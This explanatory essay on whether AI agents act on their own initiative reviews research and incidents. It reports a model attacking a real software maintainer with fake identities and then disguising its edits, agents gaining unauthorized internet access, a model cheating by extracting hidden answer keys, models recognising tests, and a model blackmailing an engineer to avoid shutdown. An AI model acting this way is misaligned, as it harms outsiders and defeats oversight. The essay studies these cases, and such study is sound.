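A language model runs only when it receives input, so an "always-on" agent is idle most of the time, until ordinary software called a controller starts it. Suppose the small firm's manager tells her invoice agent to keep customers paying on time and sets a timer for every half hour. Each time the timer goes off, the controller passes the model her standing instruction, the agent's notes from earlier sessions and any new mail. The model picks an action or replies that nothing needs doing, and the controller waits for the timer again.

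The timer is only grade 1 for initiation, like the delayed start on a washing machine, but what the model does once the timer starts it can be grade 2. For example, it may start searching court records one evening to find out whether a slow payer is going bankrupt, and the manager may not hear about it until morning. That search is grade 2 because the model has set itself an intermediate goal.

Long tasks have a similar effect without any timer. The person names the result they want but few of the steps, then leaves the agent to work alone. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of its work grows too long, the controller has the model summarize it and continue from the summary, which engineers call compaction. The agent's understanding of its task then comes partly from a summary it wrote itself, and a mistake in that summary can affect everything it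 does afterwards.

Other agents can also prompt an agent to act, because a message from a program reaches the model as text, just as a person's request does. If a customer's purchasing agent wrote to the invoice agent to propose paying in installments, the two could exchange twenty messages before anyone at either firm read one. They would be conducting a negotiation that nobody had asked for, although each firm had started its own agent.

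### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of how much agents can do after a single request is the "time horizon" used by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon of leading models is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

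The hours measure human work. A model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, however long the model itself takes. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* breaks the calculation into three steps. Researchers time human experts on a range of tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the human time rises, and find the length at which that chance is 50 percent. The curve they fit has this form:

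*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (human time ÷ horizon)^s)*

Here *s* is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *s* were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 75 percent of nine-hour tasks and 25 percent of 81-hour tasks. It would reach an 80 percent success rate only on tasks shorter than seven hours.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger who writes as ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Doublings also don't all mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,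 reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR's time horizons don't measure whether a model starts tasks on its own, because a researcher assigns every task. A model with a thousand-hour horizon could still do nothing until someone gave it work. A crude program with a negligible horizon can act unprompted, for example by sending an advertisement every morning.

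Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to set intermediate goals that nobody wanted. Suppose an agent chooses a new step for every ten minutes the task would take a person, and its user would have forbidden one step in a thousand. A one-hour task has six steps and a 0.6 percent chance of including a forbidden one, while a 27-hour task has 162 steps and a 15 percent chance. The error rate is hypothetical, but the risk grows with the length of the task unless agents become more careful as they become more capable.

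When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of controller. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The researchers had set the final goal, but the model set itself the goal of finding the answer key. It cheated so often that its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating.

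### The UK AI Security Institute's test

A much more serious case occurred a month later at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. Its staff were comparing two simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. They ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. They left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do.

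UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

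One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had set up. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. AISI's staff had not asked the agents to cooperate. The activity had gone on for about three days when the security team noticed unusual network traffic.

AISI's staff set the final goal of retrieving the data. Mythos 5 set the intermediate goals of getting its code into the project and winning over the maintainer, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. A person who did this would have acted on their own initiative. If a company hired a locksmith to test its safe and he burgled the manufacturer to get the plans, we would not say that the company had ordered the burglary, even though he committed it for the job.

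The setup made the behavior more likely. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent, Mythos 5, to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, and it was not instructed to leave outsiders alone. But it also broke the rules in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the agent took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 percent.

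### The replays

Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. A locksmith who believed that the manufacturer's office was a stage set would have been less guilty but would have shown just as much initiative. Such a belief does affect what would have stopped the action, and AISI's researchers tested this by replaying the incident.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) stopped the record just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and had the system summarize its work so far. They then added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then either resumed the task for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions, or answered direct questions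 about the maintainer.

After about four insertions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the scope of the test. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 insertions. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. An explicit ban therefore worked much better than facts that implied one, but it still failed 12 percent of the time, which makes it a weak safeguard. The researchers note that instructions about scope would often appear in the user's or developer's prompt instead of a summary.

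The replays also suggest why Mythos 5 continued. It often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who used such an assistant would have that file too. All the reasons that the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that allowed the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely motive was to complete the assigned task. If they are right, this is evidence that Mythos 5 did not have a project of its own.

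The researchers then built 100 other simulated security challenges to see whether the incident was a fluke. They started each one with a summary of failed attempts and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in the model's reasoning for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
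| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models with zeros at the bottom held back for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that it should not attack, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be impractical. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might therefore have attacked.

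Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behavior and how much from recognizing the test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of its runs it correctly concluded that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might act differently where they were real.

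The researchers chose difficult security tasks and switched off the filters, so the 60 percent figure doesn't estimate how often Mythos 5 would attack people in ordinary use. The experiments do show that the behavior was not limited to one unusual run, and that several models from two companies can set harmful intermediate goals when an assigned task goes badly.

### Anthropic's own incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, found in the company's own records, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. All four happened during security tests from one evaluation partner. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

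These cases are weaker evidence of initiative because a person had set the final goal, and breaking into computers was the kind of step the test called for. If a soldier fired live rounds that his army had told him were blanks, we would blame whoever loaded the rifle before we said he had decided to shoot someone. But he should stop firing if he sees blood. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found, as they did, that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating targets as simulated.

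Anthropic found three of the incidents in a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in transcripts that the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged, and found no other case as severe. This suggests that serious incidents are rare, but it doesn't give a rate, because an agent without internet access could not have caused such an incident. A reviewing model may also miss an attack when the attacking agent reasons that the target is only simulated.

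OpenClaw is software that people use to run always-on agents. In an incident outside any test, an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, after he rejected its code. Anthropic describes this on its Alignment Science Blog as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision. If a human programmer had done this, we would readily say that he acted on his own initiative. Whether the agent did depends on its owner's instructions. If the owner told it only to get its code accepted, the agent set the intermediate goal of attacking the maintainer itself, but if the owner told it to hit back at critics, the owner set that goal too.

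### How far the evidence generalizes

A few incidents can show that something is possible but not how common it is. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might lead to loss of control, such as agency, strategic deception and self-preservation. They considered whether each study measured the property it was supposed to, covered all of that property, and produced results that would hold in real use. They concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible".

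Uuk and colleagues use "weakly plausible" to describe the quality and direction of the evidence, and they say explicitly that it doesn't mean loss of control is unlikely. They judged six of the eight properties, including agency, weakly plausible. For autonomous replication, where a system copies itself to other machines, they found two studies that pointed in opposite directions. For situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, the evidence leaned slightly against.

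The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so its conclusion does not account for the AISI incident, the replays, Anthropic's reports or METR's latest horizons. At least one of its findings looks dated, because Järviniemi and colleagues found that several 2026 models often recognized that their conduct was being tested, a form of situational awareness.

The review's criteria are still useful for judging the newer evidence. The review most often criticized experiments for being too artificial, and no study scored high on whether its results would hold in real use. The AISI incident is much more realistic, because the internet and the maintainer were real, but it was not a designed experiment, so it could not show what caused the behavior. The replays were better for identifying causes, because the researchers controlled which information the model received, but they were simulations.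 Together, the incident and the replays make a stronger case than either does alone. Both concern security challenges, though, so they provide little evidence about how an agent would behave while booking travel or managing a firm's invoices.

### Which grade the evidence supports

The evidence firmly establishes grade 2. Agents set intermediate goals that nobody gave them, including some that the people in charge would have rejected immediately. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, calls the deception in the AISI incident "anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals", meaning goals that help achieve another goal. "Anecdotal" is fair for the incident alone but too cautious given the replays and the 100 scenarios.

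In everyday speech, we often say that someone acted on their own initiative even if the action reaches only grade 2. We say this of the locksmith, although he was trying to do the job he was hired for. Writers who say that AI already starts actions nobody asked for are right in this sense.

Grade 3 requires an agent to set a final goal. Mythos 5 might have met that standard if it had kept attacking the project after finding the protected data, or had given up on the data to pursue something else. No agent did anything like this in these incidents, and every agent whose assignment is known was still working on it, sometimes by appalling means. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that a model's motives are hard to analyze, and outside observers can't always tell a final goal from an intermediate one. Researchers have therefore tried to devise tests for whether a system has goals.

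The line between the two grades also depends on how specific the instructions are. When AISI told agents to retrieve a piece of data, an attack on an outsider was clearly an extra goal. If the manager told an always-on agent only to make her business grow, it could enter a new market, borrow money or start a quarrel with a competitor, and each would count as an intermediate goal. The agent would still be at grade 2, but it would be making most of the decisions she used to make.

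## Do AI systems make choices of their own?

An AI agent given a vague instruction to grow a business would pick the markets, suppliers and prices, and most people would say that it chose them. People also say that a thermostat decides when to turn on the heating, but they don't mean that it weighs options. Philosophers and computer scientists have devised tests to distinguish choosing from reacting. The tests give conflicting results in some important cases, and language models are among the hardest to classify.

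### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people can explain the same object's behavior in more than one way. They can take the "physical stance" and predict what it will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics. They can also take the "intentional stance", treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do what makes sense given them.

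*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a curve, but saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. The intentional stance suits the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo very well, because a mechanical description would be an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and easy to understand.

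An advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require knowing whether AlphaGo is conscious. But it makes agency depend partly on the observer, since someone who could follow all of AlphaGo's numbers wouldn't need to mention winning to explain its moves. The same drawback applies to I. J. Good's suggestion that a machine makes a judgment when its designers don't fully understand its logic.

### A test based on behavior

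Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They call a system a device if a rule linking its inputs to its outputs describes it best, and an agent if a goal does. An observer records what the system does, works out how probable that behavior would be under each description, and updates the odds with Bayes' rule:

*new odds that it is an agent = old odds × (chance of the behavior if it is an agent ÷ chance if it is a device)*

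Suppose a warehouse robot tends either to turn left at a junction or to seek its charger. The charger has always been on the left, so the robot's past behavior fits both descriptions. An engineer moves the charger to the right, and the robot turns right three times in a row. If a charger-seeking robot turns the correct way 90 percent of the time, it has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729, chance of doing this. If a left-turning robot turns right by mistake 10 percent of the time, its chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. The behavior is therefore 729 times as likely if the robot seeks its charger. An engineer who began with odds of 9 to 1 against charger-seeking should now accept odds of 81 to 1 in favor. Orseau and colleagues start from even odds, which would give 729 to 1.

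The answer depends on which devices the engineer considers. If the charger has a lamp on it, a robot that simply turns towards the brightest light would also have turned right three times. The evidence would then count against the left-turning rule without showing that the robot has a goal.

In their experiments, Orseau and colleagues moved a figure around a grid containing four colored balloons and tested whether it behaved more like a device or an agent. A device could react only to the square in front of it and its own last move, while an agent headed for one of the balloons. The test considered more than 100 trillion possible devices. When the figure ran in circles for 25 steps, the test favored a device by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the test favored an agent by about 900 to one. The test still classified the figure as an agent when it took 66 steps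 to make a journey that needed only 36. A figure that headed for one balloon and then switched to another counted as an agent only if the calculation allowed for changes of goal.

The calculation is much harder for a language model. A fair list of devices would have to include rules as complicated as the model itself, and it isn't clear what prior probability those rules should have.

### A test based on consequences

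Behavior can also look purposeful by accident. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) imagine a rock exactly the right size to block a pipe. A test based only on what the rock does might classify it as an agent, because it is perfect for stopping the water. But the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents as systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently.

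They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time and on the left 10 percent. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends 75 percent of the time and slips the opposite way 25 percent. If it sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is 70 percent (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If it sets off to the left, its chance is 30 percent.

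Now suppose the ice gets worse, and the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four. The two chances swap, so a real mouse with enough trials to learn this will set off to the left, away from where the cheese usually is. It does so because of where its actions lead, whereas a clockwork mouse that always sets off to the right will carry on as before.

A finished thermostat fails this test. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooling unit and leaves the thermostat alone. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns the unit on and keeps it running as the room gets colder. Its designers pass, because they would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the cooling unit. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. They say the same about most systems that learn by trial and error.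 Training in a different environment would have produced different behavior, but the behavior no longer adapts once training ends.

The engineer could apply this test to the warehouse robot by swapping the wires to its wheels, so that a command to turn left made it turn right. A robot that only followed the light would then steer away from its charger every time, while one that learned to reverse its commands would pass the test.

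*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition under the name "functional agency", and notes that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people who study human behavior. It is unclear whether a language model meets the definition. The model's numbers don't change after training, so on a strict reading it fails, as the thermostat does. But Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because it is easy to tell them that the consequences of their actions have changed, and people can tell a language model this too. If the small firm's invoice agent learned from an error message that its "send" function now deleted emails, it could look for another way to reach the customers. The model's numbers would stay the same, but the record it works from would change, and so would its behavior. That seems enough to say that the whole agent, model and record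 together, chooses its means.

The same method can help show which outcomes matter to a system, because an experimenter can change one consequence at a time and see whether the behavior changes. Experiments on language models show that this is a better guide to a system's goals than asking the system about them.

### Do language models have consistent preferences?

To choose between ends, a system has to favor some outcomes over others. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model two at a time, and the model had to answer "A" or "B" to say which it would prefer. They then tried to give every outcome a score that would predict these answers:

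*chance of preferring x to y = Φ((average score of x − average score of y) ÷ √(variance of x + variance of y))*

The scores vary from one answer to the next, which allows for some inconsistency. Φ uses the bell curve to turn the gap between the average scores into a probability. If x's average score is one point higher than y's and the two variances add up to one, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

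The scores predicted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones, and larger models also contradicted themselves less. If a model answered by tossing a coin, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, in which it chose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent did. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models picked the option with the highest score for that model more than 60 percent of the time.

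Probably no one intended all of these preferences. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although Mazeika and colleagues note that its answer to a direct question may contradict this. They conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense", which would mean that models already have goals that no person chose for them.

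This conclusion is less secure because they presented each pair in both orders and combined the results, so a model that always picked the first option would seem indifferent. Earlier studies reviewed in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) found that models' judgments shift with the order of the options and the wording of the question. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) examines such shifts by rewording the same decision, for example by changing how the 100 people whom a treatment program would save are described.

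People are inconsistent in this way too, as Mazeika and colleagues point out, so sensitivity to wording does not rule out choice. But a score averaged over several versions of a question may be a poor predictor of what a model will pick in a particular conversation.

Chawla and colleagues tested seven models whose weights anyone can download and found inconsistencies that remained even when the wording and order were fixed. In one task, a runaway car had to kill one of two people. The model gpt-oss-20b tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

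Chawla and colleagues use a stricter standard than counting cycles. If a model picks A over B and B over C 80 percent of the time each, a single ranking with random noise implies that it will pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. A model that picked A over C only 65 percent of the time would break this rule without forming a cycle. Their results and those of Mazeika and colleagues can therefore both be correct, especially since Chawla and colleagues tested fairly small models.

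They explain the inconsistencies as a mixture of several rankings, each consistent by itself, which they call a "parliament of thoughts". Such a mixture could arise because a model learns from millions of authors with incompatible values, and then from many people who rate its answers by different standards. Gpt-oss-20b's answers about the runaway car fitted a mixture of about four rankings, while Gemma 4 31B's fitted only one.

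Some of the mixture probably has nothing to do with values. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed about three rankings even when it compared the populations of American cities, which have only one correct order. Patchy knowledge is a more likely explanation for this than rival perspectives.

### Do preferences affect what models do?

A consistent preference might still make no difference to a model's behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the preference tests on seven models and found very consistent rankings, which predicted 94 percent of the choices held back for checking. They then told each model that it was competing to write the best essay, grant proposal, report or translation, and that if it won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving people of a certain nationality. The model had ranked this outcome near the top in some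 cases and near the bottom in others. Other AI models judged the work without knowing the prize.

Zhou and Ackerman also tried other ways of changing the quality of the work. A figure of 50 percent means the change made no difference.

| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|
| A prize the model ranked high instead of one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" instead of "a skilled essayist" (or the equivalent for other tasks) | 61.2% |
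| An added appeal to make an effort | 76.8% |
| A harmful cause as the prize instead of no prize | 40.5% |

None of the seven models reliably did better work, in any of the four tasks, for the chance to bring about an outcome it had ranked highly. The models could do better work, since a plain appeal for effort improved it. This experiment is close to the test that Kenton and colleagues propose, because it changes what the work leads to and checks whether the work changes.

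Harmful causes are an exception. Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and the models did worse work for those causes, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. Some consequences therefore do affect how models behave. Zhou and Ackerman also mention an earlier study in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had little or no consistent effect on their task performance.

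Together, these experiments support grade 2 for choice, and grade 3 only in a limited sense. A model will choose between a park and a clinic if someone asks it to or if a task leaves that decision open, and larger models choose fairly consistently. The experiments don't show that a model will work towards the outcome it prefers when nobody has raised the subject. We would doubt a person who said they cared deeply about saving lives but worked no harder to save them.

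### Training and written principles

Developers try to influence these choices through training and, increasingly, through written principles. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this and how to prevent it.

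They mainly blame a gap in training. The safety training for Claude 4 consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and did not cover agents that use tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on patterns from the text it first learned from, which included science fiction about badly behaved AIs. Two results fit this explanation. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and it misbehaved less after extra training on stories about well-behaved AIs.

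Kutasov and colleagues then compared different kinds of training data. An experimental version of Claude misbehaved in 22 percent of the test dilemmas. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI doing the right thing in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also included good reasons for doing the right thing, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1 percent.

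A set of examples one twenty-eighth of that size worked just as well, even though it did not resemble the test. In these examples, a person facing a dilemma asked Claude for advice. Most of the improvement came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent. Training on advice also improved the model's results in separate audits, while training directly on dilemmas like those in the test did not.

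This is good evidence that training can shape how a model chooses in situations its developers did not include in the training. It is weaker evidence for Kutasov and colleagues' suggestion that the model has learned to reason about ethics. The training examples explained reasons to the user, and a model could learn to behave better from them without using those reasons when it acts. The experiments also used fictional dilemmas and older models.

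Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a less encouraging assessment in Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training had narrow effects, but the team's assessment suggests that the better methods have not solved the problem. Lindsey adds that newer models can work out more of an answer without writing down their reasoning, which will make it harder to find out why a model chose as it did.

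OpenAI is also giving its models more to decide. In October 2026 it reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, a model has to use good judgment where its instructions run out, but it must still serve what people want and accept their supervision.

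Suppose a customer answers the invoice agent's third reminder by writing that his wife has died and he needs more time. Ordinary billing software would send a fourth reminder on schedule. The manager has never said what to do in such a case, and no rule covers it. An agent with good judgment might stop the reminders and tell the manager about the message. OpenAI wants its models to be able to handle this kind of decision.

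The instruction to follow human intent narrows the choice, because the agent has to work out what the manager would want rather than what it would prefer. Models are not fully reliable at this either. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested models' numerical estimates of a person's preferences. If a model estimates that someone would pay $50 for one lamp and $30 for another, it should also estimate that they would pay $20 to swap the second for the first. Ford and colleagues found that no single set of values could accurately reproduce the models' answers. An agent might therefore try to follow the manager's wishes faithfully and still treat similar customers differently, because it has no stable estimate of what she wants.

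*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the new version as similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Its main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious weakness if models are to rely on judgment, because they need it most in difficult cases.

### Is a trained disposition a choice?

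Someone could accept all these findings and still deny that a model chooses anything. Training fixes the model's numbers, and those numbers determine how likely each answer is. On this view, the developers made the choice during training, just as the person who sets an alarm clock decides when it will ring. Kenton and colleagues give this objection some support, saying that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

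The usual reply is that people acquire their dispositions too. A cashier may return a lost wallet because her parents raised her to be honest. She chose neither her parents nor her genes, but nobody would say that her parents returned the wallet. Dias Ferreira similarly allows that an agent can be autonomous even if its goals originally came from outside.

This reply shows that an acquired disposition can lead to a choice, but not that it always does. A thermostat's behavior also comes from someone else, and a thermostat doesn't make choices. Whether a model does depends on how much its developers had already settled. If they train it on thousands of blackmail scenarios and it refuses to blackmail someone in the next one, they have settled its response almost as firmly as a programmer who writes a rule. If they train it to advise people about copyright disputes and it then has to deal with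 a grieving customer, nobody has settled what it should do. The comparison with an alarm clock fails in the second case, because the person who sets a clock knows when it will ring.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is enough. Fourie contrasts the standard view that agency requires mental states, such as beliefs and desires, with a functionalist view that it depends on what a system can do and comes in degrees. Christian List's definition counts corporations as agents and could include machines too. Other philosophers define agency by the way living things keep themselves alive, and two of them, Barandiaran and Almendros, conclude that current language models are not agents. These definitions, like Margaryan's four criteria, matter mainly for credit and blame, and the law can decide who is responsible without settling which definition is right.

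The comparison with upbringing also overlooks that developers can retrain a model and compare many versions until they like the result, whereas parents cannot repeat a childhood. Developers are therefore more responsible for a model's dispositions than parents are for a child's, even when they fail to predict a particular choice.

The other difference is scale. A dishonest cashier affects one shop, but every copy of a model shares the same dispositions. Models from competing companies may not differ much either, since Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of different models become more alike as the models get larger. A shared bad disposition could lead to the same bad choice in thousands of firms at once, even if each agent was only filling a gap in its instructions.

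## Can AI invent new technologies?

An AI agent that picks its own methods will sometimes pick one that nobody has used before. If the method works, the agent has invented something. But people may have posed the problem, done most of the groundwork or checked the answer. An AI that supplied one missing step deserves less credit than one that worked out the whole solution. People contributed a great deal to AI's inventions in 2025, but by the autumn of 2026 they often did little more than state the problem.

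### AlphaEvolve

In 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs. Google's data centers had by then been using one of its inventions for more than a year. The invention was a rule for deciding which job goes to which computer, which matters because a computer that has run out of memory can't take on another job even if half its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve searches for better programs in a loop, which *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes:

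1. People write instructions for the task and supply a program to start from. They also supply an evaluator, a program that scores candidates. For the data centers, this was a simulator that tried each rule on past workloads.
2. AlphaEvolve takes some programs from its database and puts them into a prompt for a language model.
3. The language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the changed programs and scores them.
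5. AlphaEvolve adds the best of the programs that work correctly to its database and returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve also uses features such as program length to keep a variety of programs, so that its search doesn't narrow to one idea too early.

The search that produced NASA's antenna worked similarly, but its recipes could contain only two kinds of instruction. AlphaEvolve's language model edits ordinary Python programs, which can be hundreds of lines long according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). It can therefore replace a program's whole method as well as adjust its numbers. Its changes are also better than random ones because the model has learned from an enormous amount of human-written code.

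*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) reports that a new scheduling rule devised by the AI system of the same name recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. The system also simplified a circuit in Google's AI chips and sped up software that Google uses to train its models.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers and accounts for much of the computation in AI and computer graphics. Multiplying two 4×4 grids by the method students learn takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs 49. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. The saving grows with the size of the grids, because a program can divide a large grid into 16 blocks arranged 4×4, divide each block the same way, and save a little at every level. Two 1,024×1,024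 grids can be divided this way five times, so the new method needs 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, about 10 percent fewer.

People contributed most through the evaluator. AlphaEvolve found the methods, but people had to describe very precisely what a good method would do. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applied AlphaEvolve to a wide range of mathematical problems, notes that the user typically provides the evaluator. The experts studied in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which scores would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. For example, if a data center's simulator ignored the time it takes to move a job, the winning rule might move jobs constantly.

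### The Navier–Stokes problem

Mathematical proofs already have an evaluator. Lean, a programming language, lets a computer check every step of a proof, so nobody has to design a new score for each problem. People still have to check that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered since the 1930s whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

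OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company's AI agents solved the problem. On September 1, 2026, its researchers heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems, so they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups of agents to prove that a fluid's flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without friction. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them this solution, and used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups.

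AI agents proved that a fluid starting at rest can reach infinite speed under a smooth outside force, by forming a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

OpenAI's researchers helped much as a laboratory director does, by choosing the problem and moving staff to the most promising project. But a director who did only this would not have invented what the staff came up with.

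The larger human contribution came earlier, from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. The solution relied heavily on their work, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. They had found a way to combine an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. Their method required an outside force that was not smooth, so it did not solve the prize problem. The agents found a way to keep the force smooth. Another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI learned of their progress and adopted their method, and that OpenAI denies this.

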